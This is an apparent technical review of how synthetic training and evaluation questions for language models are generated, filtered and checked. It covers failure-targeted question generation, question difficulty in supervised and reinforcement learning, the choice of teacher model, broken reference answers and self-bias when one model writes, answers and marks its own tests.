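A student usually improves after training on questions based on its failures, but it might have improved as much with other questions. The teacher's answers may contain knowledge the student lacks, and they show it how to set out a solution. If the questions resemble the test, practicing on them also helps. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to vary only one part of the training, such as whether the questions target this student's failures, how difficult they are, or how strong the teacher is.

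### AutoDetect's thousand examples

Cheng and colleagues trained six models on data from AutoDetect, in which GPT-4 searches for questions that a model answers badly. Each model trained on about 1,000 questions from its own examination, with GPT-4's reference answers. These are the scores of five of them before and after training, in percent:

| Student | IFEval (following instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
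|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 32.3 → 42.5 | 18.9 → 25.9 | 13.4 → 18.7 |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 44.2 → 51.8 | 51.9 → 65.0 | 31.7 → 36.6 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 51.2 → 54.3 | 42.9 → 54.8 | 32.9 → 40.9 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 70.1 → 72.6 | 75.4 → 79.9 | 55.5 → 61.0 |
| Llama3-70b-Instruct | 76.9 → 79.1 | 92.2 → 92.4 | 79.3 → 81.1 |

Llama3-70b gained almost nothing on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve, but 4.6 points on the harder MATH.

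These figures don't show that targeting helped. GPT-4 was much stronger than most of the students, so its answers could have taught them new methods or a better layout. The questions also resembled the tests. GPT-4's instructions for mathematics called mainly for word problems, like those in GSM8K, and many of the instruction-following questions set rules about format and wording, as IFEval does.

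A comparison with other sources of questions is more informative. Llama2-7b-Chat trained in the same way on each of these:

| Source of questions | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.3 | 18.9 | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| *Self-Instruct* | 35.7 | 21.5 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| OPRO | 34.8 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| PAIR | 37.2 | 24.6 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| AutoDetect | 42.5 | 25.9 | 4.7 | 18.7 |

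*Self-Instruct*, which does not search for failures, produced about a third of AutoDetect's gain on IFEval and GSM8K. OPRO does search for failures, and the student failed 95% of its programming questions, yet training on them helped no more than *Self-Instruct*. Collecting questions the student fails is therefore not enough to match AutoDetect's gain. AutoDetect also works through a long list of topics, and its advantage may come from this wider coverage as much as from targeting. Testing a version with the same topics but no search for failures would have separated the two effects.

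Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama2-7b-Chat on the questions AutoDetect had written for GPT-3.5, and these helped less than the questions written for Llama2-7b-Chat itself. GPT-4 wrote the answers to both sets, so new knowledge and better formatting are less likely to explain the difference. But GPT-3.5 was the stronger model, so questions designed to expose its weaknesses were probably harder. They may have been too hard for the smaller student, whether or not they matched its weaknesses. Questions written for a different model of similar strength to Llama2-7b-Chat would have made a fairer comparison.

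Repeating the process brought smaller gains. Llama2-13b-Chat's IFEval score rose from 34.3% to 43.3% in the first round, then to 45.4% in the second and 47.1% in the third. This pattern would appear if the student quickly learned the expected form of an answer, but also if it corrected its worst weaknesses first.

### Choosing seeds with and without the student

*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares student-guided generation with static generation, which does not depend on the student. The comparison used four students with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with its own dataset: GSM8K, the easier levels of MATH, logic puzzles, and the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers.

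In each round, a program picks 1,000 seeds from the dataset and the teacher writes a new example from each. The student then trains from its original parameters on all the examples so far. The program picks seeds at random in static generation, and based on how the current student answers them in the guided versions.

The best guide overall was the student's uncertainty, measured as the average of −log *p* over the tokens of its own answer, which requires neither a judge nor a reference answer. Static generation needed 33% to 100% more examples to match the best guided method on each dataset.

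This is the strongest evidence here that guidance helps. The teacher and the writing prompts were the same in both cases, so new knowledge and better formatting could explain why every student improved, but not most of the difference between methods. The seeds came from the benchmarks' training sets, so the advantage may not carry over to tests that are less similar to the seeds. The estimate is also somewhat inflated because Kessler and colleagues picked the best of several guided methods after seeing the results.

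Students' scores also rose sharply when they trained on the original questions with the teacher's answers in place of the dataset's. The researchers attribute this gain to clearer formatting and better reasoning steps. In the Game of 24, one student reached 85.0%, while its teacher, o3-mini, scored 22.6%. The teacher built new puzzles backwards from known solutions and a program checked them, so the student could learn from correct solutions that the teacher would often not have found on its own.

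Choosing seeds that the student had answered wrongly was less reliable. It matched the best methods on MATH and the Game of 24 and did well on the logic puzzles, but it was much worse than random choice on GSM8K, possibly because a single wrong answer can come from a slip or a faulty reference answer. Lion's equal mix of hard and easy instructions was hardly better than random choice overall, and the judging made it far more expensive. Lion's developers had not compared their mix with random seeds.

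Seeds the student was uncertain about were usually also difficult. On GSM8K, they led to better students than seeds the student was confident about, and the teacher wrote harder questions from them on average. Some of the benefit of guidance may therefore come from difficulty in general.

### Difficulty in supervised training

In supervised training, the student imitates worked solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, sorted three datasets by the length of their solutions and split each into equal thirds. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third:

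| Training data | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

The first two rows show scores on competition mathematics, and the last row shows scores on MMLU. The hard third of the data never produced the best score, although it contained more text and probably more that was new to the student.

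The best difficulty depended on the amount of data. Removing the hardest tenth of OpenR1-Math helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the easiest tenth helped only when the set was large. In further experiments, intermediate difficulty worked best for any given number of examples, and the best level rose with more examples or a stronger student.

Liu and colleagues explain this by dividing the student's loss on a test into three parts:

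test loss = training loss + generalization gap + extrapolation gap

The generalization gap is the additional loss on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The extrapolation gap is the further loss on the test problems. Suppose the training loss is always 0.2. With 1,000 easy problems, the gaps might be 0.1 and 0.5, for a total test loss of 0.8. With 1,000 hard ones, the generalization gap might be 0.7, because the student has seen too few examples to learn the general method, and the extrapolation gap 0.1, for a total of 1.0. With 100,000 problems, the totals might fall to 0.67 for easy problems and 0.45 for hard ones.

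Experiments with generated arithmetic problems, where the number of operations sets the difficulty, fit this account. Students trained on easy problems improved on easy tests but got worse on hard ones, while those trained on a few very hard problems got worse at every level. Similarity to the test is therefore part of the explanation, since the extrapolation gap is smaller when the training problems are as hard as the test problems.

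However, solution length is only a rough measure of difficulty for this student. The link between longer solutions and lower pass rates was found in a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. A small student may also have trouble imitating a long solution to a fairly easy problem.

*LPDS* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on variations of school problems that kept the logic of the originals. Training at any level of difficulty raised accuracy on the full test, but the harder variations raised it more consistently. All the students practised on the same kind of problem as in the test, which could explain why they all improved, but not why the harder variations helped more consistently.

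With very little data, the solutions seem to matter more than the problems. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), ten problems with five solutions each worked about as well as 50 problems with one each. Fifty examples can't teach much mathematics, so the student probably learned how to set out its reasoning.

### Difficulty in reinforcement learning

A student trained by reinforcement learning, unlike a supervised one, has to find the solutions itself. In GRPO, a common method, the student makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt is scored as its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones score 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight have the same result, they all score zero, so the student learns nothing from that problem.

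If the pass rate is *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is:

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

If the student attempts a problem in groups of eight, 34% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, whether it solves the problem 5% or 95% of the time. As the student improves, its success rate on the hard problem moves towards 50%, and the problem becomes more useful. Its success rate on the easy problem moves towards 100%, and at 99% only 8% of groups are mixed. This favours hard problems, provided that the student solves them occasionally.

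In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared training on the easiest, middle and hardest tenth of the problems, as well as on a random tenth, with the same number of training steps. These are the gains on GSM8K in percentage points:

| Student | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
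| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The hardest problems worked best for all four students, though a random selection came close for two of them. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps with the hardest problems had mixed results, compared with 4% for the easiest. Qwen3-4B also did best on a much harder competition after training on the hardest problems, but its lead over the untrained model was only one question out of 15.

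Better formatting might explain these gains, which can't have come from a teacher's knowledge because the students learned only from their own attempts. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it started at 60.6% or lower, while Cheng and colleagues measured 75.4% for the older and smaller Llama 3. Some of Qwen3-14B's early failures may have been correct answers that the marking program rejected because of their format, and the "hardest" problems may include many of these.

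The result reversed for smaller students and harder problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Adding levels 4 and 5 to the training set lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 21.5% to 18.7% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 38.4% to 36.6%. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47% either way.

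The 1.5-billion-parameter model even did better on level 5 problems when it had trained on none of them (14.9%) than when it had (12.5%). Dataset size does not explain this, because a random subset as small as the easy one did worse than the full set. Yadav and colleagues suggest that such small models rarely solve the hard problems in training, so those problems add mostly noise. The hardest tenth of a set of school problems is probably still within reach of a 14-billion-parameter model.

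Difficulty can also change during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, repeatedly measured the student's pass rates on GSM8K and selected problems from a chosen band of difficulty. A student that stayed with medium problems reached 64.5% accuracy. One that moved from easy problems through medium to somewhat harder ones reached 65.9%, but fell to 64.1% after moving to the next band. These figures are averages of three runs, and the differences are small. The student that moved up had also started with easier problems, which may have helped.

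All such experiments depend on identifying the hard problems correctly. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, counted a MATH problem as hard if a small model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems that were hard in at least one of two measurements were hard in both. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. Pikus and colleagues used five attempts per GSM8K problem, so their easy, medium and hard sets must have overlapped in true difficulty. That would usually make the effect of difficulty look smaller than it is.

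Chakma and colleagues also re-examined problems that earlier researchers had called "unlearnable" because a student occasionally solved them but hardly improved. They found that the student did improve on these problems, about a third as fast as on the "learnable" ones. Such problems may therefore have some training value but be a poor choice when the training budget is limited.

The two kinds of training therefore limit difficulty in different ways. More examples can make hard problems worthwhile for a supervised student, but they don't help in reinforcement learning if the student never solves any of the problems. A student in reinforcement learning, though, never has to imitate a solution unlike its own. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports a 1% to 2% advantage for supervised training on generated reasoning tasks, and attributes it partly to rewards being scarce on hard problems. Concentrating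 on hard tasks raised the results on those tasks by only 2.62% and lowered the results on other tasks.

### Who should write the answers

Developers often choose the strongest model they can afford as the teacher. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this choice with 20 teachers and five students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. All the teachers responded to the same 100,000 instructions, so only the responses differed.

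Larger teachers were often worse than smaller ones from the same family, a result the researchers call the Larger Models' Paradox. Students generally learned more from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than from the 27-billion one, and more from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than from the 405-billion one. In a separate comparison with one student and a different set of instructions, the student averaged 16.2% on two tests of general instructions after training on responses from Qwen2.5-72B, and 5.7% after training on responses from GPT-4.

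The larger models in a family presumably contain at least as much knowledge as the smaller ones, so style is a more likely explanation than new knowledge. GPT models graded both tests, and Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly as a teacher because its responses were shorter and the graders gave longer ones higher scores. The average combines the two tests' scores, and only one of them corrects for length. The study also didn't test mathematics, where a program could have checked the answers.

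To predict which teacher will suit a student, Xu and colleagues propose a compatibility-adjusted reward:

CAR = *r* / (1 + *β* × *L*)

Here *r* is the average quality of a teacher's responses according to a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. *L* is the student's average loss on those responses before training, and is higher when the text is less like what the student would write. *β* is 3. Suppose one teacher's responses have a quality of 12 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have 10 and 0.7. The first teacher gets 12/4 = 3.0 and the second gets 10/3.1 = 3.2, so the second ranks higher despite its lower quality score.

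The formula's ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with their ranking by students' results, but the quality score alone reached 0.87. Compatibility added little, and some of that gain may come from the choice of *β*. The paradox therefore looks more like a set of exceptions than a general advantage for weaker teachers.

Mathematics gives clearer evidence that the student's size matters. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. They compared long solutions, with reflection and second thoughts, with short ones, and also solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with those from one with 3 billion. These are average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent, for five of the students:

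| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The three smallest students did better with short solutions and the others with long ones. The two smallest also did better with the small teacher. Some of these gaps are fragile. For example, two AIME problems account for more than two fifths of the 3-billion-parameter student's gap between long and short solutions.

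Every student trained on the same problems, so similarity to the test can't explain the differences between teachers. The form of the solutions probably explains part of the differences. Training on long solutions, or on solutions from the large teacher, mostly changed how often students used words such as "wait" and "but". A small student may copy these signs of careful reasoning without being able to do the reasoning. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone.

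Neither study compared different question writers, so neither gives a reason to prefer a weaker one. A developer can have the strongest available model write the questions and a different model, better suited to the student, answer them.

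## Telling hard questions from broken ones

A student model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to its ability. The reference answer may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, or the question may leave out a number that the solution needs. Automatic marking can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The most common reason for rejecting them was that they used a different language, format or notation from the reference answer.

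### How failures collect faulty questions

As the LLM2LLM example showed, selecting a student's failures also selects faulty questions. How large their share becomes depends on the student. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 questions, 50 of them are broken, and the marking records a failure on every broken one. A student that fails 20% of the 950 sound questions adds 190 genuine failures. The developer sees 240 failures, and 21% of them are spurious. A better student fails only 5% of the sound questions, which adds about 48 genuine failures, so 51% of its recorded failures are spurious. If *b* is the share of broken questions and *f* is the student's failure rate on sound ones:

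spurious share = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With 5% of the questions broken, this gives:

| Failure rate on sound questions | Recorded failure rate | Spurious share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 21% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 84% |

The list of failures gets less reliable as the student improves, even though the questions stay the same.

In practice, a weak student sometimes passes a broken question by making the same mistake as the teacher. For example, it would pass the temperature question if the reference answer were 36.8. Better students may therefore fail more of the broken questions, which would make the problem worse than it appears from the table.

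*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found wrong labels in SST-2, a set of film review sentences labeled as positive or negative. A model with 70 billion parameters gave 136 of the recorded labels a probability below 5%, and 67% of those labels were wrong. Of the 45 labels it gave a probability below 0.7%, 75% were wrong. Using this model to choose test examples led to poor estimates of its accuracy, while using a model with 7 billion parameters worked well.

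Image classifiers show a similar pattern in one test but not in another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 67% of the ImageNet-V2 pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled. But in ImageNet-A, which also consists of pictures that models got wrong, about 10% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the original ImageNet. Selecting the pictures that models fail therefore doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels, so a developer has to measure it.

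*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) examined 100 of a model's failures at answering questions about images before training the model on such failures. Of the 100, 45 were the model's errors, 37 came from wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. The sample contained 20 failures from each of five question types, so the shares among all failures may differ.

Faults in seed questions can also spread to the questions written from them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K reappeared in later benchmarks built from it, sometimes in many variants.

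### AutoDetect's audit of 150 questions

Cheng and colleagues had three people check 150 questions from AutoDetect's examinations, 50 for each of the three tasks. The annotators judged 98.0% of the questions reasonable and 87.3% of GPT-4's reference answers correct. They agreed with 88.7% of the judge's verdicts on whether the target model had failed.

Agreement among the annotators was moderate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree, was 0.439 for the reference answers. If 87.3% is the average over the three annotators, two of them would agree by chance 78% of the time, and this kappa means that they agreed about 88% of the time. Two annotators would then have disagreed about roughly one reference answer in eight, which is about as many as they judged wrong.

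GLM-4-Air and Mistral Large had the lowest average failure rates of the commercial models in the study, at about 27%. If 12.7% of GLM-4-Air's questions had wrong reference answers and it failed all of them, those questions would account for almost half of its failures. For Llama2-7b-Chat, which failed 69% of its questions, the same share of wrong reference answers would account for at most 18% of failures.

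These figures show what is possible, but they are not estimates. The audit sampled questions from all ten models' examinations, including questions the models had passed. GLM-4-Air's examination may have had more or fewer wrong references than average, and GLM-4-Air may have passed some of those questions by making the same mistake as GPT-4. Because the audit covered only 150 questions, the overall share of wrong references could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%. The disputed verdicts don't resolve this uncertainty, because a judge can pass wrong answers as well as fail correct ones. Most of the weakest model's failures are probably genuine, but the audit can't show how many of GLM-4-Air's were.

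### What each check confirms

Developers have several ways to check a question and its reference answer:

| Check | What a pass means | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second model | Another model accepts the answer or reaches it too | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Agreement among sampled answers | The student usually gives this answer | The usual answer may be wrong |
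| Running code | The program produces this output | The question may describe a different program |
| Formal or symbolic verification | The answer follows from the formal statement | The statement may not match the question in words |
| Retrieved evidence | A source supports the answer | The source may be wrong or out of date |
| Human audit | People accept the question and the answer | People may overlook errors in difficult questions |

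Some filters test none of these things. Evol-Instruct's discard rules mainly remove refusals and rewrites that add nothing. In self-guided self-play, the guide's quality score measures a theorem's relevance and simplicity.

### Asking other models

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a model rewrote problems in ways that should have left the answer unchanged. Models from three other families answered the rewrites, and a rewrite passed only if the most common answer from each of the three matched the original answer. The developers had hoped that at least 90% would pass. The pass rate was 88% for rephrased problems, 82% for those with distracting details, 77% for those with new names and 74% for those moved to another domain.

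Some of the rejected rewrites presumably changed the problem, but others may have been sound and too hard for one of the three models. A strict panel therefore removes some of the difficult questions the developer wanted.

The committee in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* had the same weakness. Its three models voted on the 100 failures, and the committee rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but it also discarded 15 of the 45 real errors by the model. Of the 35 failures it kept, 30 were real errors. The developers calibrated the committee on the same 100 cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

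Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### When the majority is wrong

Without a second model, a developer can use the student's most common answer as the reference, as DiagEvo does. This works if the student is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt has a 40% chance of being right. The probability that at least two of three attempts are right is:

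0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

The vote is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. With nine attempts, it is right only 27% of the time. If each attempt had a 60% chance of being right, the same votes would be right 65% and 73% of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, voting can select the correct one even if each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, provided that the wrong attempts are scattered among the other answers. Voting therefore removes random slips but not consistent errors, which are the weaknesses an examiner most wants to find.

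*Tempo-Zero* (2026) checked models' majority votes on multiple-choice questions about videos against answers computed by a program. The most common of eight answers was wrong on 56.8% of the questions for a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On 21.3% of the questions, the smaller model gave the same wrong answer all eight times, so even a filter that required unanimity would have kept those questions.

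### R-Zero's reference answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, rely on such votes for their mathematics questions. Their student answers each question ten times, and they keep the question if three to seven attempts give the most common answer. They treat very low agreement as a sign that the question is ambiguous or badly posed. But the filter also removes questions on which eight or more attempts agree, where the vote is most likely to be right.

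To find out how often the votes were right, they compared them with answers from GPT-4o and, on another sample, from Gemini. These are the results for the student with 4 billion parameters:

| Round | Votes matching GPT-4o | Votes matching Gemini | Student's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5% |

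The exact accuracy is uncertain, since GPT-4o and Gemini can also be wrong, but both comparisons show that it fell steeply. One cause is that the questions got harder. The first-round student agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first-round questions and 47% of the third-round ones. The reward also favours questions on which only half of the student's answers agree, so a second answer can easily be almost as common as the first.

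The student still improved for three rounds, while the accuracy of its reference answers, as measured with Gemini, fell below half. A wrong reference answer often does less harm in reinforcement learning than in an examination. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong attempts did not match the wrong reference answer, so they correctly received no reward.

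This tolerance has limits. In another experiment in the survey, a model's average on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of its training data had wrong reference answers taken from its own mistakes, and by 9.8 points when all of it did. These losses may understate the harm, because almost all the training studies in the survey used Qwen models, and one Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test even when its rewards were random.

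Huang and colleagues found no particular accuracy at which training breaks down. Their smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when about 71% of its references were still correct. They suspect that a loss of variety in the questions also contributes.

Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite trend in D²Evo, where the share of majority answers matching GPT-5.2's rose with each round. But they used the third-round student to answer every round's questions, so their figures show that the questions improved. R-Zero's figures also depend on how well each round's student could answer the questions.

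### Programs, proofs and sources

A program can remove arithmetic mistakes, but the question can still be flawed. Suppose the teacher translates the temperature question into the expression 85 − 48.2. Python or SymPy will return 36.8 without catching the mistake, which happened before the program ran. In code tasks, tests written by a model can also be faulty. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

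Formal proofs have a similar limit. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that nobody could prove.

Combining checks can still work well. One system in the survey takes the student's most common answer, translates the claim that it is correct into Lean, and looks for a proof. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. In one comparison, students trained with this check averaged 35.4% on nine benchmarks, while students trained with the true answers averaged 35.6%.

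The teacher can search the web for evidence on questions of fact, as in ProbeLLM by Huang, Jiang and colleagues. But the pages it finds may be wrong or old. An encyclopedia article from 1970, for example, would support the outdated answer that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania.

### Unsolved or unsound?

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPT-Zero, in which one model writes and solves optimisation problems, such as planning production for the highest profit. To write a problem, the model produces a mathematical formulation, a program and a story that describes the problem. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solves the formulation. OPT-Zero rejects the problem if it has no solution or if the profit could grow without limit. Gurobi's result becomes the reference answer.

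The model then receives only the story and makes eight attempts to reconstruct the formulation and write a program that solves it. Over 15 rounds, it failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems that Gurobi had solved. It succeeded one to six times on 32.3% and seven or eight times on 12.0%.

Some of the problems in the 55.7% may be unsound even though Gurobi had verified every formulation, because nothing guarantees that the story matches the formulation. The prompt requires the writer to include every number in the story, and the attempts to solve the problem provide an indirect check.

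One of the paper's early stories has two possible answers because it omits whether a company must make whole units. The company makes two products, with a profit of $5 per unit of A and $4 per unit of B. Each unit of A takes 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labour, and each unit of B takes 3 units and 2 hours. The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours. If it can make fractions of a unit, the best plan is 7.5 units of A and 35 of B, for a profit of $177.50. If it can't, the best plan is 8 of A and 34 of B, for $176. OPT-Zero would accept either answer because it allows an error of 1%, but if the answers differed by more, it could mark a correct reading as a failure.

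Suppose the writer had left the limit of 100 hours out of the story. Gurobi would still return $177.50 for the formulation. A careful reader of the story would make 60 units of A and none of B, for a profit of $300, and be marked wrong every time. The result would be zero successes in eight attempts, the same as for a sound problem that was far too hard or one that the student failed by chance.

OPT-Zero discards every problem that the model never solves, which is reasonable for training. On six sets of optimisation problems, the share that Qwen3-8B-Base solved rose from 68.4% to 90.3%, so the problems it kept must have been sound often enough to be useful. An examiner who followed the same rule would lose the hardest sound questions. The rule also keeps some ambiguous problems, because a problem looks moderately difficult when the student guesses the intended reading only some of the time.

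A developer needs information from a source other than the student to tell unsolved problems from unsound ones. If several stronger models read only the story and reach the recorded answer, the problem is probably sound. If they agree on a different answer, someone should compare the story with the formulation. If they disagree with one another, the problem may be ambiguous or too hard for them as well.

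### Auditing the failures

People can check both whether a question makes sense and whether its answer is right, but they make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, have wrong reference solutions. Checking every question is also expensive, and the checkers must be able to solve the hard ones.

A small audit can still be useful if it samples the recorded failures of one model. Suppose a model fails 27% of its questions, and experts find that 40 of 100 randomly chosen failures are spurious. The model's genuine failures then make up about 16% of all the questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 19%. The experts would also have to audit some of the passes to find failures that the marking missed.

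## Bias when one model writes, answers and marks

A wrong reference answer tends to favor the model that wrote it. If a teacher has wrongly recorded 36.8 as the answer to the temperature question, it will probably give 36.8 again when it takes its own test, and the program will mark it right. The teacher may also choose topics it handles well, phrase the questions in its own style, and give generous marks to answers that resemble its own. Removing the bias from only the questions, the reference answers or the marking can therefore leave it in the other two.

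### Three models that each came first in their own test

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, measured this self-bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote it scored all three translations from 1 to 6. The researchers chose languages with little training data because the models still make different mistakes in them. In a trial with Chinese, all three translated almost perfectly.

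A program turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. The measure of self-bias is:

self-bias = average rank in the model's own test − average rank in the other models' tests

A negative value means that the model does better in its own test. These are the average ranks over the four languages:

| Model | In its own test | In the other two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.483 |
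| GPT | 1.222 | 1.516 |
| Claude | 1.123 | 1.673 |

Each model came first in its own test. Claude came last in both of the other tests, and its self-bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

To separate the sources of bias, Xu and colleagues also had the models do only one job at a time, either writing texts for translations that an independent program scored, or marking translations of texts from a collection written by people.

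| The model's job | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Marking the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Only Claude's results clearly fit the researchers' conclusion that the biases from writing and marking compound. Adding marking to writing increased the bias of all three models, but for Gemini and GPT, marking alone produced more bias than both jobs together. This comparison is rough because the marking-only test used different texts.

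The formula can also indicate bias in a fair test. Suppose three models are equally good and Gemini's test is fair, so each model's average rank in it is 2. If GPT and Claude always put themselves first in their own tests, Gemini's average rank in those tests is 2.5. Gemini's self-bias is then −0.5, although only the other two tests are biased. Rankings by people would have avoided this problem.

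### Easy texts and a familiar style

Xu and colleagues propose two causes for the bias in the texts. The first is that a model avoids writing what it cannot translate. In the main experiment, each model had to supply a reference translation with every text. When the models wrote only the text, the translations got worse. On a scale where lower is better, the average score for Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49, while the average for Claude's rose only from 3.89 to 4.07.

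Repetition may be another explanation for Gemini's large change. About 22% of the texts it wrote without a translation got stuck repeating the same words, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. If this happened less often when Gemini also had to translate, that alone would have made its texts easier to translate.

The second proposed cause is style. The bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts, and Claude's was −0.763 in Bemba. The prompts varied the topic, length and style, but each model's texts still resembled its own texts on other topics more than another model's texts. A model may be better at translating text written in its own style, and may also give the translation a higher mark.

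One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini's translation drops the repetition and ends with "carrying out various other activities". Such repairs were rare. When Gemini translated its own repetitive Aymara texts, 90% of the translations were still repetitive, compared with 94% for GPT and Claude. Repetition can't explain why Claude, which had none, had the largest bias when it did both jobs.

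More varied texts reduced the bias from writing. The researchers compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least varied, in Bemba and Aymara. Gemini's bias was −0.240 with the least varied texts and −0.170 with the most varied, and Claude's was −0.205 and 0.045, respectively. But when the models also marked, GPT's bias was about the same with both sets, and Claude's was still −0.600 with the most varied texts.

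Writing in English also helped reduce bias. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In a separate experiment with open-ended chat questions, Gemini and Claude had almost no bias in English. GPT's was −0.205, nearly the same as in Bemba, so using a well-supported language does not always remove the bias.

### Silencer's three sources of bias

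Many tests have definite answers and need no judge, but their reference answers can be biased. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such tests with seven models. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models to get a relative score. A model's self-bias is its relative score on the test it wrote minus its relative score on a test written by people. For example, if the reference models average 60% on both tests, and the model gets 60% on the human test and 66% on its own, its relative score rises from 1.00 to 1.10, and its self-bias is 0.10. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

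They then measured three possible sources separately:

| Source | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | Human questions with the model's answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human questions in the model's wording, with human answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |

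The three figures for mathematics add up to 0.137, more than the total of 0.103, so the sources must overlap. Wrong reference answers were by far the largest source. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the answer key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test.

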